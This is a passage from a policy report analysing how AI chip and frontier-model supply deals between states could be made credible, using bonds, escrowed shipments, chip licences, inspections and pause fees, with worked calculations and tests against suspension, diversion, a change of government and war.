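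*The Compute Coalition*, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, proposes a coalition that pools resources with the supplier instead of against it. The United States would lead an informal network of democratic allies that contribute land, electricity, capital and parts of the chip supply chain. Members could approve each other's investments faster and agree common safety standards. The most useful proposal for a buyer is export rules that favour members, negotiated with allies instead of simply imposed by Washington. Such rules could make licences easier to get. But the paper describes no penalty for a supplier that withdraws them, and Washington has already dropped one system of preferential access, the Biden administration's rule of January 2025.

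The United States founded Pax Silica with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel in December 2025, and its declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American think tank. In the copy published by the Government of Lithuania, signatories promise only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology. Six months after the founding, the order against Anthropic's models covered all six partners.

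Ten members, including India, Japan and the UAE, signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. It sets up five working groups on matters such as supply chains and technology security, but creates no treaty obligations (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The State Department has announced a $250 million fund for Pax Silica, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

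| Arrangement | Members | What a member could count on |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | The United States and 24 others | Consultation, and a promise to try to provide access |
| Compute coalition (proposal) | The United States and democratic allies | Easier licences and faster approval of investments, while Washington agrees |
| Pooled supplies (proposal) | Buyers only | Whatever access the group can negotiate |
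| Joint frontier model (proposal) | Buyers only | Use of the model, if members stay and the chips arrive |

Membership may still be worth having. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Biden-era rule would have made India seek licences for advanced chips, while Pax Silica offers access, so far without a licensing requirement. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of ORF America, a think tank, calls it the best available forum of its kind. However, he found few tangible results by the summer and warned that it will weaken unless partners see clear benefits. China's official Science and Technology Daily calls it an "exclusive small circle". The EU is pursuing both membership and its own capacity. It joined after adopting a package to strengthen European chips, AI and cloud services, according to CADE's *EU joins Pax Silica declaration on AI and chip supply chains*.

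### What the supplier loses when buyers diversify

A supplier state has reason to object to all this, because its companies lose sales and its government loses influence over what buyers do with AI. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that leading American developers depend on exclusive models for revenue, and that the US government would probably not welcome a free rival that undercut them after four months.

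Losing sales does not always make the supplier less reliable. If a buyer orders 30% fewer chips, the supplier's future gains fall from 4 to 2.8, but it also has fewer chips to take back for its own companies, so it is less tempted to do so. In a security scare, however, an official who fears that foreigners will misuse a model has the same reason to cut off a small customer as a large one, and less to lose by doing it.

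Diversification can also reduce what the supplier invests in the relationship. Kranton observes that a supplier is less willing to build something useful to only one buyer if that buyer can easily go elsewhere. For example, a cloud company might hesitate to build a secure data centre for one ministry or to train a model on the ministry's language. The ministry could commit to buying a minimum amount for several years in exchange for that investment.

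A supplier can therefore reasonably ask a buyer to limit its alternatives, as Washington did with G42. The notional buyer stays honest without a pledge as long as its fallback is worth no more than 0.25 a year, so the supplier could accept some domestic compute and an open-weight model, and ask for a deposit if the buyer went further. A supplier that demands exclusivity but puts nothing at risk gives the buyer a strong reason to diversify. Leicht similarly warns exporters that if their terms look unsafe, middle powers may try to build their own frontier models and fail, and the exporters will still lose the sales.

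China's experience suggests that a buyer's outside option can also keep a supplier selling. According to Leicht, Washington has hesitated to restrict chip exports to China partly because doing so would push Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. Most American allies have no chip industry that could do the same, so he thinks the United States might sell to China while refusing to sell to a joint project by its allies.

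## A worked agreement that combines the mechanisms

Suppose the notional supplier state agrees to let its companies deliver chips and access to a frontier model to the buyer state for four years. As before, each side gains $1 billion a year from the deal and has a discount factor δ of 0.8. The supplier could gain $3 billion by breaking the deal in a calm year and $7 billion in a shock year, and the buyer could gain $3 billion by diverting its chips. Without further terms, neither side would keep the deal for even a year, because the three years after the first are worth only $1.95 billion to each, and either could gain at least $3 billion by breaking it.

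### The terms

| Term | Amount | Trigger | Who decides | Failure it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged delivery | Eight half-yearly shipments, which the buyer pays for through escrow | The chips arrive, and the last count found no unexplained gap | Inspectors | A side takes the money or the chips and leaves |
| Supplier's bond | 3, at 4% interest, returned after year four | The supplier ends the deal without cause | Panel of three | The supplier gains by leaving |
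| Joint reserve | 1 from each side | A side breaks the deal, or chips go missing | Panel | Diversion, or a break by the supplier |
| Chip licences | Six months of use | The chips pass inspection | Any two of the supplier, the buyer and a neutral body | Diversion, or a remote shut-off |
| Inspection | 500 chips, chosen at random by serial number | Each licence renewal, or a complaint | The neutral body | Diversion that nobody reports |
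| Pause fee | 3.5 a year, charged by the day; the buyer gets 1 of it | Any suspension by the supplier, whatever the reason | Nobody, since it runs automatically | An emergency that would otherwise end the deal |
| Notice | 72 hours, or 30 days for listed essential services; dangerous functions can stop at once | The supplier wants to suspend | The supplier, with written reasons within 48 hours | A sudden cut-off |
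| Restoration | Access returns after 14 days | The supplier gives no fresh reasons, or the model passes a test named in advance | Panel | A suspension without an end |

The reciprocal hostage is a data centre that both sides own in a third country. In normal times it rents computing time to customers who accept interruptions, and the rent pays for replacing old chips, so each share keeps its value of 1. If the supplier ends the deal without cause, it forfeits its share. The buyer gets half of that share as computing time worth 0.5, and a neutral fund gets the other half. The buyer loses 3% of its own share for every 1% of its chips that inspectors cannot find, and the whole share if it breaks the deal outright.

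If the supplier leaves, the buyer's chips are still worth 2.44 to it as long as they keep running. The holder of the bond pays the buyer for any of that use it loses because licences lapse, and sends the rest of the bond to the fund. Computing time from the reserve brings the buyer's total to 2.94. If the deal ends on schedule instead, the key holders sign licences for the rest of the chips' lives. A buyer in year four would then expect one more year of the deal and three years of use, worth 2.95 in all, so it gains nothing by provoking a break.

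*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets deadlines that a chip deal can borrow. Each party keeps a register of its chips, updates it at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any. A party that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Inspectors get access to a suspected site within 24 hours.

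A party may withdraw at any time, but it loses its pledges if it does. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a party generally cannot leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it. Finke also argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them no plausible way out.

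### What each side would lose

The bond will have grown to 3 × 1.04⁴ = 3.51 by the time the holder returns it. In year one the supplier is four years from getting it back, so it values the bond at 3.51 × 0.8⁴ = 1.44. In year four it is only one year away and values the bond at 3.51 × 0.8 = 2.81. The last two columns below add the future gains, the bond (for the supplier) and the reserve share of 1.

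| Year | Future gains | Value of the bond to the supplier | Supplier's loss from breaking the deal | Buyer's loss from wholesale diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 1.44 | 4.39 | 2.95 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.80 | 4.24 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 2.25 | 4.05 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.81 | 3.81 | 1.00 |

In a calm year the supplier would gain 3 by leaving but lose at least 3.81, so it stays. Pausing would also gain it 3, but the fee is 3.5, so it delivers. In a shock year it would gain 7 by leaving, which is more than any loss in the table. Pausing gains it the same 7 for a fee of 3.5 and keeps the deal, so it pauses for a year and comes back. As the fixed term runs out, the supplier has fewer future gains to lose, but the return of its bond gets closer and makes up for most of that. Its loss from leaving therefore falls by only 0.58 over the four years.

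The buyer's gain from diversion is much smaller than 3 because diverted chips stop working when their licences expire. With six-month licences, the gain is 0.61, which is less than the buyer's loss in every year. A shock on the supplier's side does not change this, because even a buyer that expected the supplier to leave tomorrow would have its share of 1 at stake.

The buyer's condition depends on both the licences and the reserve. Without licences, the buyer could gain 3 by diverting chips, so it would divert them even in year one, when it has 2.95 to lose. With licences but no reserve share, it would comply until year four, when it would have nothing left to lose.

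At their own discount rate, the supplier's officials lose 3 − 1.44 = 1.56 by locking up 3 for four years, out of gains worth 2.95 over the whole deal, so they would probably still sign. All these calculations assume that the buyer has its full stock of chips from the start, always with three years of life left. In the first two years, while shipments are still arriving, both the gain from diversion and the harm from a break would be smaller.

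### A suspension like June's

Suppose that on a Friday evening the supplier's commerce ministry orders the model shut off for all foreigners at once, citing national security, as Washington did in June 2026. The listed hospitals and emergency services should keep their access for 30 days. The buyer's chips keep running because the supplier cannot stop their licences on its own, so the buyer's ministries can move routine work to an open-weight model.

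The supplier pays very little. If the parties price model access at a quarter of the deal, 18 days without it costs the supplier $43 million, of which the buyer gets $12 million. Losing $43 million from someone else's budget won't deter an official who believes the model will help attackers. The supplier's bond is the larger threat. If the ministry has given no new reasons by day 14, it has to restore access or risk the panel declaring a break, which would cost the supplier that bond.

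A ministry can get around that deadline by writing a new page of reasons every two weeks. The named test is meant to prevent this, but a government may not want a test. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick explained the end of the June controls by saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which no panel could certify.

The agreement also cannot keep the model running. The weights are on the developer's servers, and the developer will obey its own government, as Anthropic did, even if that breaks the 72-hour rule and the hospitals' 30 days. Quorum control works for the chips only because they are in the buyer's building. If the model is suddenly suspended, the agreement gives the buyer some money, a date and somewhere to run a weaker model.

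### Missing chips

In year two, just after a renewal, a company in the buyer state sells a tenth of the chips to an excluded customer. It earns only about $61 million because the customer knows the chips will stop working within six months. At the next renewal, the inspectors ask to see 500 chips, about 50 of which should be missing, so they are practically certain to notice. The buyer state loses 30% of its reserve share, or $300 million, along with the use of the sold chips. The remaining 0.7 of the share is still more than the 0.61 it could gain by diverting the rest of the chips.

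Very small diversions are also unprofitable. If 1 chip in 1,000 is missing, the sample has only a 39% chance of detecting the diversion, but the expected penalty of about $1.2 million is still twice the gain.

The buyer may say that the chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss this "missing chips problem" in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* and suggest refusing licences to the missing chips, which restores some confidence whether or not the buyer is telling the truth. They also suggest that a party that has cheated could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. In this deal, the buyer could earn back part of its forfeited share by passing, say, four monthly counts in a row.

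The supplier's loss is harder to repair. The excluded customer has had up to six months of computing, and nobody can take back a model it trained in that time. The agreement also fails completely if the chips never move and the excluded customer rents time on them remotely, because inspectors would find every chip and the key holders would renew every licence. Harack and colleagues expect little improvement here, and give agreements to share AI chips the same rating today as after five years of serious work on verification.

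### A government that rejects the deal

A new government takes over in the supplier state and places no value on the deal's future gains, so only the bond and the reserve share give it a reason to stay. Together they are worth 2.44 in year one, 2.80 in year two, 3.25 in year three and 3.81 in year four. The calm-year temptation is 3, so this government would leave in the first two years and stay in the last two, when it is closer to getting its predecessor's money back.

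The supplier state should therefore sign early in a government's term, so that the same government is still in office during the two weak years. This helps less if the new government also doubts its own survival. With a one-in-five chance of losing office each year, its δ is 0.64, the pledges are worth only 2.44 to it in year three, and it leaves the agreement then too. A government that won its election by attacking the deal may value leaving at more than 3, in which case it could leave in any year.

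When the supplier leaves, it forfeits the bond and its share of the reserve. The buyer gets $2.94 billion. It would have had $3.95 billion if the deal had run its course from year one, or $3.69 billion from year two, so it loses about $1 billion or $750 million. It also has no source for the next generation of chips. The key quorum can keep the buyer's existing chips running, and it still prevents the buyer from diverting them after the supplier has gone.

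A waiting period adds little to a deposit. According to Finke, the Paris Agreement on climate change let no party withdraw in its first three years and then required a year's notice. The United States left as soon as the rules allowed, rejoined, and used the same article to leave again four years later. The rules delayed each exit, but the United States forfeited no deposit by leaving.

If the buyer's new government rejects the deal, it can stop buying and lose its share of 1. The supplier gets nothing for its lost sales, because the buyer posted no bond.

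### A war

War breaks out in year two, and the supplier could now gain 20 a year by keeping the chips. If it expects the war to end within the year, it pays 3.5 to pause, which is less than the 4.24 it would lose by leaving. The buyer gets 1 for the lost year, and deliveries resume afterwards.

The deal ends if the supplier expects a longer war, lasting until the end of year four. It would be pausing every year, so it has no future gains to protect. Leaving costs it the bond and the share, worth 2.80 together, while pausing for one year costs 3.5. The pause fee was meant to keep the supplier in the agreement, but here it gives the supplier a reason to leave.

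For wartime, drafters could replace the yearly fee with a rule that war suspends the agreement but cannot end it. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has a similar clause, under which a party that gives notice of withdrawal while fighting a war stays bound until the war is over. No party has ever tried to withdraw, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined, so nobody knows whether the clause would hold. In the chip deal, a suspension rule would at least leave the terms in place for when deliveries can resume. The agreement should also name war and sharp rises in chip prices, because the Vienna Convention lets a party leave over a fundamental change of circumstances only in narrow cases, and only if the parties did not foresee the change.

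War also gives the buyer more reason to divert. If excluded customers pay three times as much, the gain from diversion rises from 0.61 to 1.84, more than the buyer has to lose in years three and four. Anyone drafting this agreement in a tense region should ask the buyer for a larger share.

The two parties could also end up on opposite sides of a conflict. The supplier would then have armed an enemy with chips that it cannot switch off alone, and a third country under pressure from both sides would hold the bond. No supplier state would sign without an exception for that case. The exception needs a test that the supplier cannot meet just by declaring an emergency, and I don't know of a good one. Open fighting between the two armed forces would be clear enough, but a supplier would want to act before that.

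### Terms that work against each other

Chip licences move part of the risk from the supplier to the buyer, so the pledges have to change too. Without licences, the buyer would need a share of a little over 3 to keep it honest in year four, but it would not need the bond to compensate it for lost use, because its chips would keep running after a break. With licences, a share of 1 is enough, but the buyer may need up to 2.44 from the bond. If the supplier asks for licences and refuses to post a bond, the buyer carries all of the transferred risk.

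The reserve is both a hostage and a fallback, and using it as a fallback can weaken it as a hostage. As drafted, the agreement gives the computing time, worth 0.5, only to a buyer whose supplier broke the deal. If a buyer that had diverted chips could use it too, diversion would cost that buyer only 0.5 in year four, less than the 0.61 it would gain. Even if only innocent buyers could use the reserve, raising the value of the computing time from 0.5 to 1 would make a supplier's break in year four worth 3.44 to the buyer, compared with 2.95 for carrying on, so the buyer would look for ways to provoke one.

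The bond and the key quorum protect the buyer only if they don't fail together. If the supplier can pressure the neutral key holder, the licences lapse. If it can also pressure the bond holder, the buyer is left with at most six months of use and the computing time, or 1 instead of 2.94. The two holders should be in different countries, and neither should depend on the supplier for defence or banking.

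Doubt about the bond holder also weakens the supplier's commitment. If the supplier sees an even chance that the holder would return the bond under pressure, its expected losses from leaving fall to 3.67, 3.34, 2.92 and 2.40 in years one to four. It would then leave in year three even if conditions were calm. In a shock, it would leave as early as year two, because leaving would cost less than the pause fee.

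### Other packages

Several published proposals also combine a number of devices, though they aim to limit dangerous AI development and not to keep a buyer supplied.

| Package | What a party loses by breaking it | Who can stop the chips | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked agreement | Its pledges and future gains | Two of three key holders, by refusing to sign | At any time, by giving up its pledges |
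| flexHEG agreement based on verification | The other side's restraint | Nobody, through the hardware | It stops proving that it complies |
| flexHEG agreement based on rules in the chips | Little at once, if it has found a way around the rules | Approving states, by refusing updates | Slowly, by making chips outside the scheme |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Hardware, trade, and possibly the data centres themselves | The coalition, by seizure or force | With 12 months' notice, after giving up its large chip clusters |
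| Finke's limit on training compute | Mainly its reputation | Nobody | With 4 months' notice, after extraordinary events |

Aarne and Petrie think the version of flexHEG based on verification would probably be more stable than the one that builds the rules into the chips. With verification, if one side cheats, the other can respond immediately. When the rules are in the chips, a state that secretly finds a way around them gets a head start while its rivals' chips are still restricted. The worked agreement has the same weakness, because a buyer that learned to bypass the licence check could gain 3 again. It never has more than 2.95 to lose, so it would cheat in any year. The supplier should therefore want the location checks and the counts to continue even if it trusts the licences.

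The version with rules in the chips also depends heavily on a neutral signatory. Aarne and Petrie propose that all approving states sign each new rule but that a majority can extend the old one, so that no single state can shut everyone down. They admit that with three approvers, two can act together against the third. In this agreement, the neutral body can likewise join the supplier to stop the buyer's chips, or join the buyer to keep diverted chips running.

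In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China has to agree to every challenge inspection. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself, although both would keep using their own intelligence agencies. The treaty is meant to prevent human extinction, so its penalties are far harsher than a forfeited bond, running from extra monitoring and sanctions to sabotage and air strikes. None of them compensates an injured party. The treaty also mentions stronger hardware options without adopting them, including switches that let each side permanently shut off the other's clusters. A buyer of chips should refuse such a switch, since an erratic supplier could use it to disable the buyer's clusters for good.

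Finke chose four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the remaining parties could keep up with a newcomer. Four months is too short for a chip buyer, who needs much longer to find a new supplier.

Most of the failures in the four tests come from people and institutions, such as a ministry that doesn't pay the fee, a holder that gives in, or a panel with nothing it can test. Published work covers these failures less than it covers the technology. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an agreement into rules, institutions and technical mechanisms, but study only the mechanisms.

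The technology isn't ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews four other international proposals, including a "Global Compute Pause Button" that combines training caps, offline licensing and chip registries, and finds that all four depend on mechanisms that don't yet exist at the necessary standard. No AI chip on sale supports the six-month licences, so two governments that wanted to sign this agreement in December 2026 would have to leave them out and ask the buyer for a share of more than $3 billion.
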